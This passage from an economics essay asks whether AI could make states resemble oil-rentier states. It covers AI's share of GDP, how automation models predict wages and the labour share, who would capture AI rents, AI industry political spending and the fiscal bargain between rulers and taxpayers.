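National accounts credit each industry with its value added, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other industries. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million for AI services and uses them to provide $10 million worth of care. The accounts credit the AI sector with at most $1 million, even if the software made every diagnosis. Generative AI is already spreading through other industries. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 37% of American workers used it by August 2025, and most of them presumably worked outside the AI sector.

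The comparison with oil holds only if AI is a separate and very large sector. A ruler can easily collect oil rent because it comes from a few wells and a few companies. If AI instead became a cheap input to hospitals, banks and farms, the gains would go to the owners, staff and customers of thousands of businesses, and a government would have to tax them much as it does now.

The more general argument about leverage doesn't require a large AI sector. A bank that replaces its clerks with software no longer has to fear a clerks' strike, whether the software costs 30% of the bank's budget or 0.3%. Cheap software would make the clerks easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues mostly have this kind of dependence on workers in mind, so a small AI sector would be weak evidence against their argument.

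A supplier can also be powerful while earning little. Electricity is a small part of GDP, but almost nothing works without it. Carvalho compares an AI company that withdraws its services from a country to workers calling a national strike. If AI became as necessary as electricity, an AI company's leverage would depend on how quickly customers could switch to another supplier.

### The present size of the AI sector

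Adding up the revenue of AI companies would exaggerate the sector's size. A model developer pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays a chip maker, so the same dollar could be counted three times. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, avoid this by estimating what the sector adds to GDP. Their preliminary figure for the United States in 2025 is about $250 billion, or about 0.8% of that year's GDP of roughly $31 trillion. By comparison, oil and other resources have supplied 35 to 45% of GDP in petrostates.

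They also estimate that the sector's quality-adjusted real output was growing by about 2,600% a year. Better algorithms contributed most to this growth, ahead of more data centres and more efficient chips. In Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI economy*, quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025, while spending by customers and investors on AI computing grew by a little over 140%.

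AI spending still rose, which an elasticity of 0.3 or 0.5 would not predict. Taken at face value, those growth rates imply an elasticity of about 1.4. If AI spending kept growing by 140% a year and the rest of the economy by 5%, AI's share of US GDP would rise from 0.8% today to about a third by 2030, so today's low share is not very reassuring on its own.

But there are good reasons not to assume the trend will continue. People are still discovering what a new product can do, so some of the growth comes from first-time users rather than from existing users responding to lower prices. Much of the spending goes on training new models, which investors finance in the hope of later sales. Computers' share of income also rose during the late-1990s boom, then fell well below where it had started.

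### An investment boom and a lasting share

Most of the news about AI and the American economy concerns investment. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies to invest about $646 billion in 2026. Plans had grown by October, when Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put Amazon's for the year at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. Together these come to about $740 billion, a little over 2% of US GDP.

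This total does not measure the AI sector's output. The companies build in many countries and also invest in things unrelated to AI. Soto and other Federal Reserve economists note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, while much of the rest was warehouses and delivery operations. But the total also leaves out the growing amount of data-centre space that the companies rent.

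Estimates of how much AI investment adds to economic growth vary widely, partly because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. For the first three quarters of 2025, the forecasting firm Pantheon attributed 0.3 percentage points of 2.5% average growth to AI-related sectors, according to Fortune. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve economists' estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.73 points out of 2.1%. In November, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reported that Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, put the contribution to recent growth at 1.3 points.

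Imports account for much of the uncertainty. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server from Taiwan, the increase in investment is cancelled out by an equal increase in imports. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*). Investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%, according to the first official estimate for that quarter (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Yet the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that imports of computers and chips reduced growth by about as much as investment in computers and software raised it (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026). His calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centres and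 power stations, which uses more American labour and materials.

Investment also has effects on the rest of the economy that these sums don't include. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) argues that AI is largely responsible for rising share prices, which have encouraged people to spend more. But data centres compete with other projects for builders, and construction of other business premises has been falling since the start of 2025. Baker adds that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling earlier. Some of the extra spending on computers therefore comes from a shortage, and could shrink once chip makers catch up.

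Even an accurate estimate of AI's contribution to growth would not show how large the sector will be later. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the four companies spent $740 billion again in 2027, that spending would still count towards GDP but would add nothing to its growth. Building a data centre is also more like drilling a well than selling oil. Kuwait became a rentier state because foreigners kept paying for its oil long after the wells were drilled.

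AI may differ from earlier booms in needing heavy investment permanently. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) explain in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, so companies have to keep buying new machines to benefit. If the four companies invested $740 billion every year, they would eventually need at least that much annual income from customers to replace what wore out or became obsolete. Customers around the world would then be paying them the equivalent of 2 or 3% of US GDP, and part of that would go to foreign chip makers and part would cover warehouses. For AI to reach the 35% that resources have supplied in Saudi Arabia, customers would have to pay more than ten times as much.

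## Whether AI would shrink labour's share of income

Even a small AI sector could reduce workers' income if banks, hospitals and shops used its software to replace their staff. Economists study this with task models like Jones and Tonetti's, in which people and machines divide the work.

### The task model

Settling an insurance claim involves reading it, checking the policy, estimating the damage and explaining the decision to the customer. If software can read claims and check policies, the insurer will use it for those tasks whenever it costs less than a clerk.

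This affects pay in opposite directions. The clerks now compete for fewer tasks, which lowers what each can earn. But claims become cheaper to settle, so the insurer can handle more of them and needs more damage estimates. Higher profits also encourage investment in more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

Economists often add that technology creates new tasks for workers, as computers created programming. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that this would continue. They break jobs into small mental operations, such as planning a step or judging a result. A new job like writing prompts for AI recombines operations from older jobs. New jobs therefore help workers only if they include an operation that machines still can't do.

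In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, only people can do those above it, and the threshold rises over time. The tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the simulations. If the number of workers is fixed at 1, output is:

output = 0.5 ÷ (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

Here *a* is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and *K* is the amount of capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. The equation holds as long as labour is scarcer than capital. Korinek and Suh initially set *a* to about 61% and *K* to 4.6, which gives workers 66% of income. The table shows what their model implies for other values, with output and wages both starting at 100.

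| Tasks done by machines | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Starting level | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 75% | Starting level | 127 | 65 | 34% |
| 75% | Doubled | 189 | 146 | 51% |
| 100% | Doubled | 239 | 36 | 10% |
| 100% | Ten times as much | 1,100 | 36 | 2% |

The second and third rows have the same amount of automation. Wages fall by about a third if investment doesn't respond, and rise by almost half if capital doubles.

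### Falling shares and rising pay

The labour share and wages can move in opposite directions. Suppose workers receive 60% of a national income of $100 billion. If their share falls to 30% while output quadruples, their total pay doubles from $60 billion to $120 billion. Capital owners' income rises sevenfold, from $40 billion to $280 billion.

The labour share can matter for workers' political leverage even while wages are rising. Workers in this example are richer, but owners have gone from having less money than all workers combined to having more than twice as much as them, and they could use it to influence politics. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a vicious circle in which inequality gives elites more influence, which weakens democracy, and the weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality.

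Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so a technology that cuts the share by 10% raises it if output per hour increases by more than about 11%.

In a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, this share is 1 ÷ ln k, where k is capital per hour. It falls as capital per hour rises, because workers gain from technologies that make use of plentiful machines.

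Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise average wages in all of them. For the United States, they estimate that cutting the share by 1%, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

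These estimates have a serious weakness, which is that they depend on the unit used to measure capital. In the simple version, cutting the labour share by 1% changes wages by (share × ln k − 1)%, where k is capital per hour of work. The American estimate implies that k is roughly $165, and the logarithm of 165 is 5.1. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars makes the logarithm about −1.8, and the formula then predicts that a falling share lowers wages. The real effect of automation on pay can't depend on the choice of unit. This objection doesn't affect the general proof, but it makes the twelve estimates weak evidence that further automation would help workers.

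Autor and Kausik also make an exception for market power. If the labour share falls because firms face less competition and charge more, workers lose income without the productivity gain that could make up for it. A fall in the share caused by AI monopolies would be worse for wages than an equal fall caused by better machines.

### Wages when machines can do everything

In the last two rows of the table, machines can do every task, so an extra worker adds only what an extra machine would add. The wage in these rows is the same however much capital there is.

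Before that point, wages depend heavily on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's values, if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by about 2% a year. If machines take over 9% each year, wage growth eventually reaches 18% a year, because investment keeps up and the remaining human tasks become very valuable. If they take over more than 18% each year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people.

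Korinek and Suh also simulate two scenarios in which every task is eventually automated, one after 20 years and the other after five. Wages collapse before full automation in both, and after only about three years in the faster one. In another scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation, but some difficult tasks remain unautomated. Wages start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again.

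These results assume that capital can grow without limit. Korinek and Suh also model an economy with an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which receives 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, and after 25 years a worker's labour is worth no more than that of the machines that could replace it. If AI also automates research, better technology raises what every worker and machine can produce, so wages could keep growing while the labour share fell.

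The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages but not about the labour share. His paper *We Won't be Missed* divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Growth can't continue without more bottleneck work, which might include producing energy and advancing science, but it can continue with a fixed amount of supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. If AGI exists and computing power keeps growing, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it.

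A worker's wage then can't exceed the value of the computing needed to replace that worker. If $30,000 of computing a year could do an accountant's job, no employer would pay an accountant more than $30,000. Output keeps growing with computing power while total pay levels off, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take a long time. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Based on a 2023 estimate, he puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He thinks capacity could reach 10^54 in the very long run, far more than people could contribute. But AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same work, in which case the labour share would fall much sooner.

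Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone needs other scarce inputs, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

This exception matters a lot in Korinek and Suh's simulation. At the start, a worker and the usual amount of capital produce about 2.1 units of output a year. After full automation, machines can earn so much without workers that renting the same capital would cost 2.3 units, so the zone would make a loss even before paying any wages. Workers who owned their machines and land could still live as before, but most workers today own little of either.

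Both models allow people to keep some jobs that machines could do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If society reserves enough tasks for people, wages can keep rising after full automation becomes possible. Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. In the simulation, wages keep rising, but the country eventually gives up almost all of the output that full automation would have produced.

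Restrepo expects less from such jobs. Patients may prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but he doubts they would refuse a team of superhuman machines. People could keep doing supplementary work, but only at a wage below the cost of automating it. A law requiring human judges would protect human work more reliably than customers' tastes would. But workers would need political leverage to keep such a law, so it could not be the main source of that leverage.

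Average pay could also hold steady while employment collapses. A firm needs a person in a job as long as machines cannot do at least one of its essential tasks. Suppose each job has four essential tasks and machines can do 95% of all tasks, spread at random across jobs. About 19% of jobs would still need a person. At 99%, only about 4% would. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that, close to full automation, total labour income can shrink in proportion to the number of human jobs while pay in each remaining job holds steady. A few well-paid people might then have considerable leverage, but most people would have none from their work.

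The difficulty of automating physical work could delay this outcome. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts Restrepo's model by making physical tasks much harder to automate than mental ones. In the adapted model, the labour share stays near one half after AI has taken over mental work, then falls to zero by year 100. This timing assumes that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If it grew by 140% a year, the rate at which spending on AI computing rose in 2024 and 2025, it would increase as much in about 23 years as the model assumes it will in 100.

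### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the American labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports a different measure, employees' pay as a percentage of all income in the economy. It was 49.6% in the same quarter, and 2026 is likely to be the first year since 1929 that it is below half.

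Much of this fall happened before generative AI. The bureau's measure stood at 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Fortune (2026) reported that it averaged 55.6% this decade up to the third quarter of 2025, when it was 53.8%. Autor and Kausik list earlier technology, globalisation, changes in competition between firms, weaker unions and demographic change as the leading explanations for the long decline.

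AI may have contributed to the latest fall in labour's share of US income, but analysts disagree. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, attributed the fall partly to companies adopting AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks most of the productivity gains behind the fall predate AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). He points instead to a decade of automation, other investment, and a slowdown in hiring after companies took on too many people following the pandemic.

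Hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, despite the record low in labour's share of income. Output per hour rose faster, by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so workers received a smaller share of what they produced.

Studies of particular occupations are better at isolating AI's effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used the payroll company ADP's records on millions of American workers to compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little, while accounting for events that affected a whole firm. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to people of the same age in the least exposed ones. Older workers in the exposed occupations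 kept their jobs, and pay changed little.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on either in any of the occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

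Both findings may be right. Employers can stop recruiting graduates without cutting anyone's pay or hours, and a survey of people who already have jobs would largely miss that. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, and the American data in mid-2025, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work on their own. Even if AI caused the whole decline among young Americans, that decline would explain little of the fall in the national labour share, because people in their early twenties earn only a small part of the country's pay.

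### Workers as customers

Henry Ford's five-dollar day, one of Holmes's examples, suggests an objection to the whole argument. Owners need customers with money, so they might keep paying workers, or support a basic income, to protect their sales.

Saint-Paul (2025) models this idea in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. For each good, one owner controls a cheap modern production method that needs a team of skilled staff however much it produces. When AI replaces those teams, skilled workers lose their extra pay and the middle class disappears. Makers of necessities keep their customers and save on staff, while makers of luxuries lose their market.

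For example, suppose everyone earns $100 and each good sells for $1 but costs its owner 50 cents to make. With no tax, people buy the first 100 goods on the list. If the government takes half of all profits and shares the money equally, everyone can afford 133 goods. The owner of the 120th good gains from this tax, because without it nobody could buy that good, while the owner of the 50th good loses half the profit.

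Owners therefore disagree about policy. An owner who could set it alone would choose a tax just high enough for people to afford their product, or would block AI if the government couldn't collect enough. If owners compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities outbid the others because their markets are larger. When lobbying also sets the tax rate, they get it cut to zero. So even in a model built around lost demand, owners' need for customers doesn't reliably protect workers.

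The model also assumes that there are too few owners for their spending to matter much for any one product, so it may overstate the harm from losing workers' demand. Every dollar of output is income for somebody, and owners who receive more of it can buy larger houses, private medical care or space travel. Firms also buy from each other, as cloud companies do when they invest in chips and data centres, and governments buy weapons and roads.

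Production would then shift away from what workers want, but it would not necessarily collapse. A recession could follow if owners saved their extra income and nobody borrowed it to invest. Governments can then spend more, or central banks can lower interest rates, without raising wages.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) finds that household consumption can fall even when prices adjust so that everything produced is sold. Consumption falls in a scenario where few people own the gains from automation, workers struggle to gain new skills and older equipment quickly loses its value. It rises when ownership is broader, automation raises productivity more and equipment lasts longer. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between these outcomes, but chose some of the most important parameter values to create a pessimistic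 stress test.

Firms in the pessimistic scenario automate anyway, because each one considers only its own profits. A car maker that replaces 10,000 workers saves all their wages and loses only the sales of the few cars they would have bought. To keep workers employed as customers, owners would have to act together or get the government to force them to.

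## Who would receive the income from AI

Income that AI moved away from workers could go to AI companies, to the businesses that use AI, or to those businesses' customers, depending on competition. Suppose an AI system can review a contract using $1 of computing, and the work would otherwise cost a law firm $200. A company with the only such system could charge nearly $200 and keep almost all of the gain. If a second company had an equally good system, the two would undercut each other until the price approached $1, and the law firm would save almost $199. Law firms competing for clients would then pass on much of that saving through lower fees.

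Who would receive the income from AI depends on what would be hardest to get more of. An AI system that reviews contracts is equally productive whether one company has it or many do, but it earns a rent only while it is scarce. If many companies had the system but there were only enough chips to review half of the contracts that customers wanted reviewed, customers would bid up the price of a review, AI companies would bid up the price of chips, and most of the gain would go to whoever made or owned the chips.

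### Frontier models

The companies that own frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are the most obvious candidates to receive the income from AI. Wossnig argues that the trained model and its brand are the scarce part of the business, because anyone can rent broadly similar chips. The leading companies keep their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, on their own servers and charge customers for each use.

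However, prices have fallen extremely fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they report that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could get 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Other estimates of the yearly fall, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

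Prices can fall without rents shrinking as a share of revenue. If a company's costs fall 13-fold and it keeps charging twice its costs, its price also falls 13-fold and half of its revenue is still profit. The timing of the fall is more informative about rents. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score drops by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, pointed out that investors have also let AI companies run at a loss, so some of the fall may reflect a subsidy to customers.

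Much of the competition comes from developers who publish their weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model or sell access to it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out, with no obvious trend. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap in 2026 at four months. The real gap may be longer, because companies may have better models they have not released.

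A lead of three months can still be valuable. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier companies also keep making any given level of performance cheaper. At Roodman and Bye's rate, costs fall by nearly half in three months, so a rival whose costs were three months behind would have to charge almost twice the leader's costs to cover its own. As long as the leader kept its lead, it could charge nearly twice its costs without losing customers. In practice, open models seem to be cheaper than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model in September and cost 60% as much.

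The leader may instead earn its premium from tasks that other models can't do. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models permanently catching up. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries. The other 5% of queries could still bring in most of the money if they were the hardest and most valuable.

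But staying ahead is expensive. Suppose a company spends $5 billion developing a model and earns $6 billion above its running costs before open rivals catch up. Economists call the $6 billion a quasi-rent, because the company would keep the finished model running for much less but would not have developed it without expecting to recover the $5 billion. At most $1 billion is rent in the full sense, and the company must then spend billions on the next model. An oil field, by contrast, can go on producing for decades after its owner has recovered the cost of drilling.

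High development costs also keep competitors out. A company with a billion customers needs $5 from each to pay for a $5 billion model, while one with 100 million needs $50. Since AI companies can serve customers anywhere, a few of them could supply most of the world. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which may or may not be enough for a price war.

Open models are also expensive to develop, and competition would weaken if their developers stopped publishing them. Government restrictions could have the same effect. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

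### Chips, data centres, land and customers

For now, chips are probably scarcer than good models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Much of what customers and investors pay AI companies therefore goes to chip makers and the owners of data centres. But high prices encourage production. Shipments of Google's AI chips, which Broadcom supplies, rose by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000. Chip makers' excess profits would last only if rivals could not copy their methods or build enough factories.

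Data centres are easier to copy, and they lose value quickly. Wossnig estimates that the most advanced chips become obsolete in two or three years, although the buildings last for 15 to 30. A company that owns a data centre during a shortage can earn a high return, but more construction should eventually bring that return down to normal.

Electricity falls between chips and land in how easily its supply can grow. Companies can build more power stations, but permits and grid connections take time, so the owner of a site that already has power can earn a rent while others wait. The supply of land is fixed. If machines could do all the work and build more machines, people would bid up the price of whatever machines could not produce, and landowners could receive much of the income from AI without having helped to develop it. Income from land would resemble oil income more closely than software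 rents do, because owners can't move land to another country to avoid the government.

Customer relationships could preserve rents even if every company's model were equally good. If switching suppliers would cost a hospital $5 million in moving records and retraining staff, it might pay its current supplier up to $5 million more than a rival would charge. However, an AI system that writes good software could do much of the work of switching. Having customers may also help a company improve its product. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback.

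### How large the rent could be

The standard rent in Wossnig's simulation is about an eighth of output because Wossnig assumes that mental work accounts for about half of the economy and that the owner of the AI model collects a quarter of the value added there. The table shows how the rent changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | AI rent as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Competition removes all of the AI owner's mark-up | None |
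| The mark-up stays constant | About an eighth |
| The mark-up stays constant, but AI takes over a growing share of output | About a fifth |
| The mark-up rises as automation advances | About a quarter |
| The mark-up and AI's share of output both rise | Nearly half |

Wossnig thinks the mark-up is likely to rise as customers come to depend on AI. A mark-up on the software that controls robots would also double the standard rent to about a quarter of output, even if AI companies gained no further power over prices.

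The standard mark-up figure comes from research by De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, who found that American firms charged about 21% more than the cost of producing one more unit in 1980 and about 61% more by 2016. Other economists dispute those estimates, which are also a weak guide to an industry where rivals give away models only months behind the best.

The leading labs currently lose money. Wossnig notes that OpenAI reportedly spends well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue, and that the labs do not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. The strength of competition in the simulation is also an assumption. A rent worth half of the economy would attract many competitors, so the highest estimate is plausible only if barriers to entry are very strong.

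Strong competition would do little to restore workers' income. When competition removes the rent in the simulation, the labour share barely changes, because the money goes to the owners of computing equipment as well as to workers.

### Why it matters who owns the industry

Even an enormous rent would not create a rentier state unless the government received it. Andersen and Ross date oil's effect on politics to the period after governments took over the industry, and find none before it. AI income, by contrast, now goes mainly to private firms.

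According to Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, a government that takes over oil production can keep all the profits instead of sharing them with a foreign company. It can also decide how much to produce and give management jobs to its supporters. Mahdavi counts 45 nationalisations since the 1930s. They were more likely when oil prices were high, other countries had already nationalised and the country was not a democracy. State-owned companies now control about 90% of the world's oil and gas reserves, according to Bauerle Danzman, in *Book Review Roundtable*.

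In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), a book about five former Soviet republics, Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal argue that countries suffer because of how they own their oil, not because of the oil itself. Private domestic owners want predictable taxes, and the government needs their cooperation to collect any, so both have a reason to agree on rules. When the state owns the oil, officials can spend the money without bargaining with anyone.

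If they are right, private ownership of AI would help to prevent a political curse. But Mahdavi also cites their argument that a government has more to lose by seizing an industry where political institutions are strong. So although private ownership helps to restrain governments, it is most secure where they are already restrained, and it would protect Americans better than people in China.

A government in financial trouble might be especially tempted to take over AI companies. In a later book, *Power Grab*, Mahdavi argues that weak leaders are the most likely to seize control of oil production, because they need money quickly to stay in office. Another possible explanation, from Bauerle Danzman, is that companies refuse to renegotiate with a leader who may soon be gone, which leaves the leader no other way to get more money. A government that had lost much of its income tax revenue to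 automation could be in a similar position.

Most countries would find it harder to seize an AI company than an oil field. In the same roundtable, Weinthal describes the "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign oil company can demand good terms before it invests, but the government can demand a larger share once the wells are drilled, because the company cannot take them away. Data centres are almost as hard to move, but a government that seized one would get chips that soon became obsolete, and would not get the model if the company kept the weights abroad. It would also need skilled researchers, or AI that could replace them, to develop the next model. The United States and China are better placed to seize an AI company because the leading ones are based there.

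### Political power without state ownership

Private owners can also turn rent into political power by paying for campaigns and lobbyists, and in the United States they have already started. Leading the Future, which supports rapid AI development and lighter regulation, is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was another major donor.

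The industry is divided, however. The Public First network opposes Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit connected with that network, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The two largest groups say they had raised more than $200 million by July, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

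Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Leading the Future then spent only $7.4 million on general-election races up to 26 October. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November.

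These results are a poor measure of the industry's influence. Candidates lose for many reasons, and a politician who watched Bores's campaign may decide not to propose a similar bill, which election results wouldn't show. But the results do suggest that voters can still reject candidates with a lot of AI money behind them.

The industry could also spend far more. If the rent from AI reached an eighth of US output, it would be about $3.9 trillion a year at the economy's 2025 size. If the owners spent 1% of that on politics, their annual spending would be nearly 200 times what the two groups had raised by July. The owners disagree about regulation now, but they might well unite against a tax on their profits.

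How many people would receive this money depends on who owns the companies. In Wossnig's simulation, the richest tenth of households own about 47% of wealth when the rent stays in the country and 44% when it goes abroad. The richest 1% own about 17% in either case. But the simulation assumes that households receive the rent in proportion to all the shares they own. If founders and early investors owned much more of the AI companies than of other businesses, wealth and political influence would be more concentrated.

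Governments may also come to rely on a few AI companies. A government whose army or tax office ran on one company's models would find it hard to punish that company. Open-weight models limit this power, because a ministry that lost access to the best model could switch to an open one a few months behind, if it had the chips to run it.

In 2026 the US government showed that it could still coerce an AI company. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing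 system in practice.

This is good evidence that AI companies are not yet too powerful to control, but it is less reassuring for citizens. A president who can take a company's best product off the market could threaten to do so unless the company provides surveillance tools or favours for political allies. The government would then have much of the control that nationalisation gave oil states, without owning the company or receiving its profits.

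### Countries without AI companies

Most countries use AI but host no major AI company. Wossnig's main example is Britain. A British customer of OpenAI signs a contract with OpenAI's Irish or American company, so the payment leaves Britain as a business expense and is hardly subject to ordinary corporate tax. In the standard simulation, about 13% of national output goes abroad this way every year.

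If the foreign owners spend all of this money on shares in British companies, they end up owning about 70% of the country's capital. If they take it home as goods instead, they own none, but less investment in Britain leaves output at about three-quarters of what it would otherwise be. A tax on AI sales inside the country could recover some of the rent, though companies might respond by offering less or by recording their income elsewhere.

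Strong competition would solve the problem of foreign ownership but leave no AI rent to tax. British businesses and customers would keep the gains as higher profits and lower prices, and the government could tax their incomes and spending as it does now. Countries like Britain therefore have a reason to support open-weight models. The United States does not share this reason because the companies collecting the rent are based there.

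Some countries without a leading AI developer would still collect rents. South Korea would earn them from memory chips, and a country with cheap electricity and plenty of land could charge companies to build data centres there. Most others would either pay rents to foreigners or, if competition were strong, have almost none to collect. Their governments would still have to raise most of their money from residents, even if AI had taken over much of residents' paid work.

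## Governments that do not depend on taxing their citizens

If AI took over much of people's paid work, governments would collect less tax from wages and would probably try to collect more from companies. Many writers who compare AI to oil expect ordinary people to lose influence as a result, because they think governments listen to whoever funds them.

### The fiscal bargain

The usual explanation of why taxpayers have influence comes from *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985), whose model is based on the rise of parliaments in western Europe. In the model, a ruler wants revenue, but the people he wants to tax can hide their wealth or move it out of his reach. He therefore offers them some say over policy, and in return they pay more willingly.

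Suppose a king taxes landowners and wool merchants at 20%, and each group earns £100 a year. Both groups oppose a war he wants to fight. The landowners can't move their fields, so he collects £20 from them whether or not he fights. The merchants would move 60% of their trade abroad if he went to war, leaving him £8 in tax, but only 10% if he kept the peace, leaving him £18. Peace would bring the king an extra £10 a year, all of it from the merchants, although the landowners are just as rich and dislike the war just as much.

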